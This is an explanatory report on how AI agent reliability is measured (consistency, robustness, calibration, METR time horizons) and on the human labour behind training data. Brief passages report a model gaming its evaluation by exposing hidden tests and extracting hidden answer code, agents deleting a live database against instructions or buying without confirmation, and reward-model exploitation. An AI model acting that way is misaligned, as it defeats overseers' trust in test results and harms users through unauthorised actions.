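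Two measures tell them apart. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* succeed. If *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt and the attempts are independent, then for each task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

pass^k = *p*^k

and researchers average the results over the tasks. A third measure, outcome consistency, is (2*p* − 1)². It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

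| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The second agent is more capable, since it can do every task. It is the better choice for someone who can retry and recognise a success. The first agent suits someone who gets only one attempt, because a few trials beforehand will show which tasks to give it.

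### Four parts of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) divide reliability into four parts, based on how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry judge equipment. They measure these parts with twelve scores between 0 and 1.

**Consistency** covers whether the agent gets the same result each time, whether it takes similar actions in a similar order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. For results, the score is the outcome consistency above, averaged over *T* tasks:

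(1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂* − 1)²

where *p̂* is the share of runs in which the agent solved a given task.

**Robustness** is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. The team introduces faults in the agent's tools (such as a request that times out), changes formats (such as renaming a database field), and paraphrases instructions. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. A low score is close to what this report means by brittleness.

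**Predictability** compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. After each task the agent rates its own confidence from 0 to 100. It is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it gives its successes higher confidence than its failures, which the team measures with the same AUC that medical researchers use. The Brier score combines the two:

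1 − (1/*T*) Σ (*c* − *y*)²

where *c* is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that states 80% confidence every time and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue to which tasks it has failed. Its Brier score is 0.84.

**Safety** depends on how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results:

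1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Rabanser and colleagues compute an overall score by averaging consistency, robustness and the Brier score with equal weights. They leave out safety because an average hides rare disasters. An agent that behaves well on 99% of tasks and causes the worst kind of harm on the other 1% would have a safety score of 0.99.

### Results for 15 models

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps, and on which people typically score above 90%. Each also attempted 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer and changes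 bookings in a database. An earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

Each model ran every task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's word choice where they could, but small differences in how servers do the arithmetic still cause some variation. In separate runs, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, changed the data formats, and used five paraphrases of each instruction.

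Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

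Perhaps surprisingly, paraphrasing did more harm than broken tools. Most recent models coped with paraphrasing on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On GAIA, a slight misreading can send the agent to a different web search, and the error grows with each step.

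Other results were better. Most models recovered from timeouts and error messages, and renamed fields rarely caused problems. Recent models broke fewer rules, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violations. Calibration also improved, especially in the Claude models.

Better calibration has not made the agents much better at identifying their own failures. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated, and it got worse in some of the newest models. On τ-bench it generally improved, but for most models, keeping only the high-confidence answers would have worked little better than keeping answers at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modest exceptions. Companies therefore can't rely on most of these agents to flag doubtful cases for staff to handle.

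### How small the improvement is

The overall score understates the progress a user would notice, because an agent that always fails still counts as perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on the Princeton leaderboard solves 16.7% of its tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is the fifth highest of the 15. Weak models start with a fairly high score, so a later model can improve a great deal without gaining many points. The scores for tool faults and format changes were also close to 1 for most models, so they had little room to rise.

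The choice of scale also affects how far apart the agents appear. Overall scores on the leaderboard run from 0.69 to 0.87, a narrow range compared with accuracies of 16.7% to 80.0%. But the best agent falls short of a perfect score by 0.13, less than half the worst agent's shortfall of 0.31.

Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but the Brier score still partly depends on it. An agent that always states its true average success rate as its confidence gets 0.75 if that rate is 50% and 0.91 if it is 90%, although in neither case does its confidence help predict which tasks it will complete. Some of the measured gain in reliability may therefore be a gain in accuracy.

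The leaderboard also shows how far real agents are from the two imaginary ones. The four most accurate agents have the four highest outcome consistencies, from 0.81 to 0.87. A task scores 0.36 for consistency if an agent solves it in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it solves it in three, so an average of 0.85 means that between 16% and 23% of tasks had mixed results. The agent with that average has an accuracy of 80%. If both figures come from the same runs, it solved between 61% and 75% of the tasks every time. That is noticeably below its accuracy, but this agent is much more like the first imaginary agent than the second, whose pass^5 was 33%.

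An earlier draft of the study made the agents look less consistent. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, but the formula mistakenly scored every task with mixed results as zero. The old figure was in effect the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed, which is still useful to know but isn't comparable with the new scores. The team also blocked three ways agents could have found the GAIA answers, including through copies posted online.

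Some of the drop on GAIA could come from paraphrases that changed the question, a problem also found in other tests of rewording. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the published procedure filtered out only stray formatting and very short texts. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Its paraphrase mentions Paris, which makes the task easier. Other paraphrases may have lost a detail, and GAIA accepts only answers that match the expected one almost exactly. Nobody tested people on the paraphrases or asked them to repeat the tasks five times.

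Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and one has only 26 tasks, so each task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of its score. They used one harness per benchmark, meaning the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Commercial harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex might give different results. GPT-4o, a much older model than many of those tested, judged whether the agents had broken rules. The choice of equal weights also may not suit every use, since an auditor may want an agent to take the same steps every time, while someone using it to brainstorm wants variety.

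High accuracy limits how unreliable an agent can be. If an agent succeeds on 99% of attempts, it can fail at least once in five runs on no more than 5% of tasks. But an airline that used it to process 10,000 refunds would still get about 100 of them wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider the objection that agents will become reliable once they are accurate enough. They think agents working alone on high-stakes tasks need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop mattering, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course for it. They point out that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they reject that forecast because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. This is their judgement, and two years of data aren't enough to settle it.

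### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a research organisation, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The model may finish them much sooner.

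METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

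where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve passes through 0.8.

Agents with the same 50% success rate can differ in the same way as the two imaginary agents with 80%. METR examined the results of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 solved about a third of these tasks every time, failed about a third every time, and solved the rest only some of the time.

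The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, METR put the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had recorded up to then. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. The 50% figure supports a claim that the model can do half a day's work, but anyone who needs it to succeed four times out of five would probably need to give it jobs of less than half an hour.

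### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Suppose that a task consists of many small steps, that the agent must get every one of them right, and that it has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of human working time. Its chance of surviving a task of length *t* is then

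*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting *S*(*t*) to 0.8 gives

*t* = *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32*h*

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. By the same reasoning, the 90% horizon should be about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

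The model roughly fitted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best performer in the METR data that Ord analysed. For Claude Opus 4.5, it predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured value. The table compares these two systems and GPT-5, with times in minutes. The last column uses a later version of the model.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Predicted, constant failure rate | Predicted, falling failure rate |
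|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 15 | 19 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 25 | 44 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 27 | 93 | 44 |

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that contradicted the constant rate. It used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^k)

If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was in the first. Every model tested had a *k* clearly below 1, typically about 0.6, the value used for the last column of the table. People had a *k* of about 0.37, so at the same 50% horizon they would do better than agents on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

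The falling rate does not fully explain Claude Opus 4.5's results either, since it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. A *k* of about 0.48 would match Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons, but the reanalysis found a *k* similar to those of other agents, which Ord found puzzling. Chance may account for much of the mismatch. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and at the lower end even the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes.

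Another possible explanation is that the tasks differ in kind. Ord noted in his first essay that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling failure rate overall, even if the rate within each task is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on a quarter of the tasks and 10 hours on the rest. Its 80% horizon over the whole set is about 27 minutes, while its 50% horizon is almost six hours. This agent is bad at certain kinds of work, which lowers its success rate on short tasks as well as long ones, but it doesn't become more likely to fail as a job goes on. A user who could identify those kinds of work in advance could trust it with much longer jobs of other kinds.

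The difference matters for any forecast of when agents will be dependable. METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a task that models now complete half the time will reach 80% success after the horizons double twice. With the larger gap measured for Claude Opus 4.5, this would take 3.4 doublings.

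Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR says that measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The two curves that fit the existing data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20, so Ord calls the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain". This is a serious gap because many uses need a success rate of at least 99%.

Even the 50% horizon has become hard to measure for the newest models. METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 still had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

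Lee also points out that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two that led its own capabilities index. This is one employer's judgement on its own tasks, and the models could have fallen short because they lacked capability as well as reliability.

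### When another attempt helps

If an automatic check can recognise a correct result, a developer can make a capable agent more reliable by letting it retry until a result passes. The second imaginary agent would then succeed on 99.97% of tasks within five attempts, but the first would stay at 80%, because it fails the same tasks every time. Retries fix what Rabanser and colleagues call transient errors, but not persistent ones. With a perfect check and a few more attempts, GPT-5's success rate on tasks of around two hours could have risen from about a half to about two-thirds, but it could not do the remaining third.

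Coding suits this method well. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, an agent can run them in seconds, and a failed attempt costs only computing time because the developer can throw it away. But tests miss some faults. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability *p*, and the check accepts every correct program but also a share *f* of the wrong ones. If the agent continues until the check accepts something, the chance that the accepted program is correct is

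*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *f* at 10%, an agent that is right 80% of the time ends up with a correct program in 97.6% of cases. On a problem so hard that only 10% of attempts are right, this falls to 53%, and allowing more attempts doesn't raise it. Reliability on such problems is limited more by the quality of the check than by the number of attempts.

An agent may also learn to exploit the check. METR (2026) found this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. In one task, the model included code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness, and the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those runs. When an agent looks for wrong answers that will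 pass, *f* in the formula is no longer a fixed property of the tests.

Tasks outside coding often have no automatic check. The scoring program in τ-bench can compare the airline's database with the correct final state because the benchmark's designers wrote that state down in advance. A real airline has no such record when a customer calls.

Retries also don't help, and can make things worse, when a failed attempt can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database against instructions, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing permanent damage, ten attempts have an almost 10% chance of causing it, so retrying increases the risk of damage along with the chance of eventual success.

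Developers can move some actions from the second category to the first. An agent can work on a copy of a database, with software checking its changes before applying them to the original, and backups make many deletions reversible. These measures limit the damage from a failure without making the agent more consistent. They help much less once an email has gone out or a payment has cleared, so for those actions a company has to rely on the agent's first attempt or have a person approve it.

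## The human work that goes into training

An AI agent that handles a refund without help still depends on work people did months or years earlier. They chose its training data, wrote and ranked answers for it to learn from, and set the tests it had to pass before release.

### Collecting and filtering data

The people who choose the training data decide which situations it covers, and so which ones will later count as distribution shift. Most of the raw material for language models is text that other people wrote for their own reasons, which developers select and clean. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example from OpenAI. To build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the researchers started with requests that customers had typed into an earlier version. They dropped near-duplicates, removed personal details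 and kept no more than 200 requests from any one customer. Without the cap, a few heavy users could have supplied a large share of the requests used in training.

Other data are created only when someone pays for them. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found a project that paid people to submit ten photographs and ten short videos of their identity documents against different backgrounds. The pay was $25 in the United States, $9 in Brazil and $7 in India, the Philippines and Mexico. Varied backgrounds would help stop a network from using the background as a shortcut, but the listing did not name the client or state the purpose.

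### Labelling, and the mistakes in ImageNet

A network learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, including the labellers' mistakes. The best-studied case is ImageNet. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), about 49,000 people in 167 countries labelled it over several years through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

Workers saw a category's definition and a set of candidate pictures, and selected the ones that fitted. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains how the organisers set the number of votes each picture needed. At least ten people voted on a first sample from every category, and a program used how much they agreed to set the number of votes for the rest. A picture of a cat needed few votes, while a picture of a Burmese cat might need five.

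*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) identifies a weakness in this method. Workers only confirmed or rejected one proposed label, so a photograph of a desk could pass as "lamp" even if it also showed a laptop and a cup, and a worker who couldn't tell two dog breeds apart had no other label to consider.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in ten popular datasets. A program flagged items whose labels conflicted with a trained network's predictions, and five Mechanical Turk workers then judged each flagged item, or a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. The researchers estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten datasets. For ImageNet, the program flagged 5,440 of 50,000 test images, and the workers did not confirm the original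 label on 2,916 of them, or 5.8% of all the test images.

| What most workers saw in the picture | Images |
|---|---|
| The program's suggested label instead of the original | 1,428 |
| Both labels | 597 |
| Neither label | 293 |
| No majority for any answer | 598 |

Only the first row, less than 3% of the test set, consists of clear mistakes with an agreed correction. But nobody rechecked the 44,560 images that the program had not flagged, so the total of 5.8% is a minimum. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports an estimate of about 20%. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the test images far more thoroughly and put the error rate at about 12%. They also found that a third of the images show objects from more than one category and that 3.8% show no object from any category, so the error rate depends a good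 deal on what counts as an error.

Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models that Northcutt and colleagues examined. But on the mislabelled images, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. People had labelled the training images by the same method, so the networks could learn the labellers' systematic mistakes.

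This probably also explains a result from Volkov and colleagues. Their new labels raised the accuracy of conventionally trained image classifiers by up to 1.2%, and that of language models that read images by 5–6%. The language models had apparently learned fewer of the quirks in ImageNet's labelling, so more of their correct answers had been marked wrong under the old labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) had already found that the best classifiers were starting to give better answers than the original labels. Flawed human work can therefore make progress look smaller than it is, as well as larger.

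Several teams have redone parts of ImageNet, although building it once seemed like a one-time job. Volkov and colleagues argue that nobody can label a collection of this size in one pass, because annotators discover errors and unclear definitions only as they work.

### Model answers and preference data

InstructGPT shows what written answers and preference data add to a language model. OpenAI started with the pretrained model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test to help choose them.

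The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For each of another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs from best to worst. Ranking is quicker than writing, and a ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

OpenAI used the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The scores are meant to predict which of two answers, A or B, a labeller would prefer:

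P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices that people made. In the last step, InstructGPT answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and the reward model scored the answers. The training program then adjusted InstructGPT to score higher, with a penalty for differing too much from the version that had imitated the contractors. The reward model let a limited number of human judgements guide training on any number of new answers.

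Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a prompt designed to help it follow instructions.

Preference data mostly changed how the small model used what it had already learned, and didn't give it more knowledge than the large one. The small model did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness than a GPT-3 of the same size, and the tuning also lowered scores on some public benchmarks until OpenAI mixed pretraining text back in. The change was still a large improvement for users, because a model's knowledge is of little use to them when its output doesn't address their question.

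The choice of examples also mattered more than their number. OpenAI trained two versions of GPT-3 on about a million examples each from public collections of language tasks. Both did slightly worse than a version trained only on answers the contractors had written. The public collections leaned towards tasks that software can score, such as classification, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

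These results depend on the opinions of people OpenAI selected, and the contractors who supplied the training data also did most of the grading. As a check, Ouyang and colleagues had a separate group who had supplied no training data grade the outputs, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as often. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the reward model learned from judgements that people often disagree about.

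### Expert tasks, practice software and tests

Current models need graders who know more than the average contractor. 茄子 (2026) explains in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* that developers now want data close to real professional tasks in law, medicine and complex programming, which requires specialists. bianet describes the specialists' work as writing difficult prompts, judging a model's reasoning and grading its outputs.

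Experts also write rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer must contain. For a contract review, a lawyer might give two points for spotting a missing termination clause and deduct one for inventing a legal precedent. Another model can then use the rubric to score thousands of answers. The rubric passes on the lawyer's judgement to the trained model, along with any omissions, since training won't reward a good point that the rubric leaves out.

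Agents also need somewhere to practise. Letting them learn on a company's live accounts would be reckless, so engineers build copies of ordinary business software, fill them with invented records, set tasks and write code that checks the results. The simulated airline in τ-bench is a small example built for testing. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says that Deeptune, a company his firm Mercor bought in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Agents in these environments learn from the results of their own actions, but people decide which results count as success.

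People also write the test questions and decide the correct answers. Tests can influence the finished model even if they are never used to adjust its weights, because developers use the results to choose between versions and decide which data to buy next. Foody says his company has experts build tests from a client's actual work, then uses the failures to identify where the model needs more training. He has an interest in saying so, but this process is common practice.

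### The companies behind the work

Model developers buy much of this labour from other companies. Silva's March 2026 report for the Dutch research centre SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, cites a count from the business database Crunchbase of almost 500 firms that collect and label data for AI. In a narrower mapping, SOMO identified at least 30 suppliers to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, including 18 for Amazon.

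SOMO relied on public information, so its list is probably incomplete. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used. Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot work out how much human time went into a particular model (*F* in the earlier formula for human time per use).

Some suppliers employ people in offices, while others run websites where freelancers pick up tasks. Newer suppliers such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit doctors, lawyers, bankers and programmers. Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, says such experts earn up to $100 an hour.

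Elsewhere the pay is far lower. A Venezuelan woman in Colombia who works for five labelling platforms told AFP (2025) that she earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. Dias found that Brazilians earned $3.50 an hour checking posts and advertisements for Meta, provided they checked 40 posts in that hour.

### Conditions, and what the companies reply

On April 16, 2026, Sama, an outsourcing firm with offices in Nairobi, announced that it was laying off more than 1,000 workers after Meta gave notice that it was ending its engagement there. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed one of them, who had worked at Sama for over a decade and earned about $230 a month before tax, which an expert paid $100 an hour would earn in under two and a half hours. The worker said that managers had blamed a Swedish newspaper's report on the intimate footage that Meta's camera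 glasses collect. Neither Meta nor Sama answered Arends's questions, so this explanation is uncorroborated.

Insecurity is also common among better-paid workers. A communications specialist told bianet that her work for a leading AI laboratory fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours in her last two weeks, after the project tripled its workforce. She also spent unpaid time waiting for tasks. According to the same article, other contractors benefit from the flexible hours and high pay. AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. They concluded that the poor conditions found in poorer countries are also widespread in the United States. The sample is small, and a union has a stake in the findings.

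Fairwork, a research project that rates employers in the online economy, had assessed four of the suppliers on SOMO's list. All scored below 5 out of 10, and only two guaranteed the minimum wage. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims, including that it had misclassified contractors and left waiting time unpaid.

The companies dispute parts of this account. Scale AI told SOMO that Fairwork's ratings were too subjective, that contributors choose when and how much they work, and that safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage. Appen, another large supplier, said it had introduced pay rates that guarantee the equivalent of the local minimum wage and that it offers wellness services to people on sensitive projects. Amazon pointed to its supplier standards, which require safe conditions and respectful treatment. The industry also argues that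 the work is valuable. *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (The National, 2025) covers one study that makes this argument, which Scale AI commissioned.

Bad working conditions can also damage the data. At 40 posts an hour, the Brazilian checkers had about 90 seconds for each post, often on complicated political subjects, and some used ChatGPT to get the answers. A developer who pays for human judgement under those conditions may unknowingly get a chatbot's answers.

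### Mending failures with more data

Much of the continuing demand for this work comes from the brittleness of deep learning systems. If a driverless car fails to recognise a stop sign behind a branch, engineers search their recordings for similar scenes or stage new ones, people label the hidden signs, and engineers retrain the network on the enlarged collection. Testers then look for the next failure. Developers of language models follow a similar process. If a model mishandles insurance claims, for example, they hire insurance specialists to write new examples.

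Engineers have to collect a great deal of data for every new sensor, and again whenever the sensor is used in conditions it hasn't recorded before. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, calls this work "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" and doubts that it can ever be finished.

Her deeper objection is that networks cannot reason as people do in the same situations. A driver who sees half a stop sign fills in the rest from experience and general knowledge, which she calls top-down reasoning. She argues that a network works only from the bottom up, by matching patterns in sensor data. More examples add patterns without enabling it to reason about a scene that matches none of them.

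Engineers can reply that coverage need not be complete to be good enough. Rare situations may never run out and still make up a shrinking share of what a system meets. Statisticians estimate that share with the Good–Turing formula:

share of new cases that are of an unseen kind ≈ *n*₁ / *n*

where *n* is the number of cases collected so far and *n*₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. Say a company has recorded a million road scenes, and 500 kinds of scene appear only once. About 0.05% of future scenes will then be of a kind not in the collection. If ten million recordings contain 1,000 such kinds, the share falls to 0.01%. The list of oddities has doubled in length, as Cummings would expect, yet a car will meet an unrecorded kind of scene only a fifth as often.

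The formula holds only if future scenes come from the same source as the recordings, so a new sensor or a new city can undo much of the progress. Whether 0.01% is good enough depends on the use. A car that passes 10,000 scenes a day would meet one unseen kind of scene every day, which is tolerable only if the car handles most of them safely or can get help from a person.

Much therefore depends on how well systems handle kinds of cases they have not seen, and the evidence is mixed. InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, though both were very rare in its tuning data. CLIP's advantage under distribution shift did not depend on having near-copies of the test images in its training data. Both results count against the view that every gap needs its own examples, and they come from systems with much broader training than the ones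 Cummings had in mind. The KataGo results support her view, since extra training on hand-built positions did not stop newly trained attackers from beating the system.

Cummings seems right that there is no natural end to fixing a system's failures by collecting more data, though she seems wrong if she means that doing so doesn't improve the system. The method works best where conditions change slowly and a missed case does little harm. Neither condition generally holds in driving or medicine, the fields she was writing about.

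### How far machines can replace the work

Developers have good reason to want substitutes for human data, since people are slow, expensive and inconsistent. For each substitute, it helps to ask who supplied the problems and who wrote the test for correct answers.

#### Self-play

Self-play reduces human work the most. KataGo trains by playing Go against a copy of itself, and the rules of the game determine who has won, so nobody has to label moves. But few tasks have rules that settle every outcome, and self-play can leave weaknesses, such as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones.

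#### Automatically checked answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers extends the idea to mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero without human examples of how to reason. The model produced 16 answers to each problem, and software rewarded correct final results and use of the required layout. The software checked mathematical results against known answers and checked programs by running tests.

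The training program then compared each answer's reward *r* with the others in its group:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training made answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Ignoring layout, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so *A* is about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve only some of the time, and they need harder ones as it improves.

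With this method, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average for human entrants. The model also began to recheck its own work, though nobody had shown it how.

DeepSeek's claim to have removed the need for human-labelled reasoning is fair, but the training still used human work. The model started from a network pretrained on a vast amount of text, and someone had to supply the problems, the correct answers and the software tests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, described the reasoning data as coming from unknown sources. DeepSeek says the science and logic questions for a later stage of training came from public textbooks and online collections. Textbook authors did not know they were writing training data, and counts of data workers do not include them.

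R1-Zero also mixed Chinese with English, was hard to read and did poorly at open-ended writing. DeepSeek corrected these problems in the released model, R1, with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, further training on general tasks, and human annotators who checked the accuracy of outputs.

#### AI feedback and AI-written data

In the same project, DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, did the ranking that contractors had done for OpenAI. It judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference. People still supplied the questions, some of which came from users who had agreed to share them, and wrote the instructions V3 used to judge the answers.

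DeepSeek trusted preference-based rewards less than software checks. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward model.

R1's later training data were also largely written by AI. DeepSeek generated several answers to each reasoning problem, discarded the wrong and unreadable ones, and kept about 600,000. Much of the filtering relied on reference answers and another model's judgement. Without a reliable filter, a developer would train the model on its own mistakes.

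After relabelling the ImageNet test images, Volkov and colleagues concluded that people working with language models currently produce the best annotations at that scale. The model saves labour on easy cases, and people remain useful where the categories are unclear.

### Spending on human data in 2026

Developers' spending on human data has risen steeply at Mercor, which serves OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though it should be falling if these substitutes were displacing people overall. Мінфін reported in February 2026 that the company paid its contractors over $1.5 million a day. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) put the figure at more than $4 million by August. Both reports give about 30,000 contractors, which implies that average daily pay per person rose from roughly $50 to $133, through longer hours, higher rates or both.

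bianet puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $760 million in early 2026 and about $2 billion in June. 茄子, relaying a financial document that The Information had seen, says that 91% of revenue in the first half of the year came from model developers and that about two-thirds goes to contractors. Two-thirds of $2 billion a year is about $3.7 million a day, close to the August figure. However, these numbers probably all come from Mercor, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

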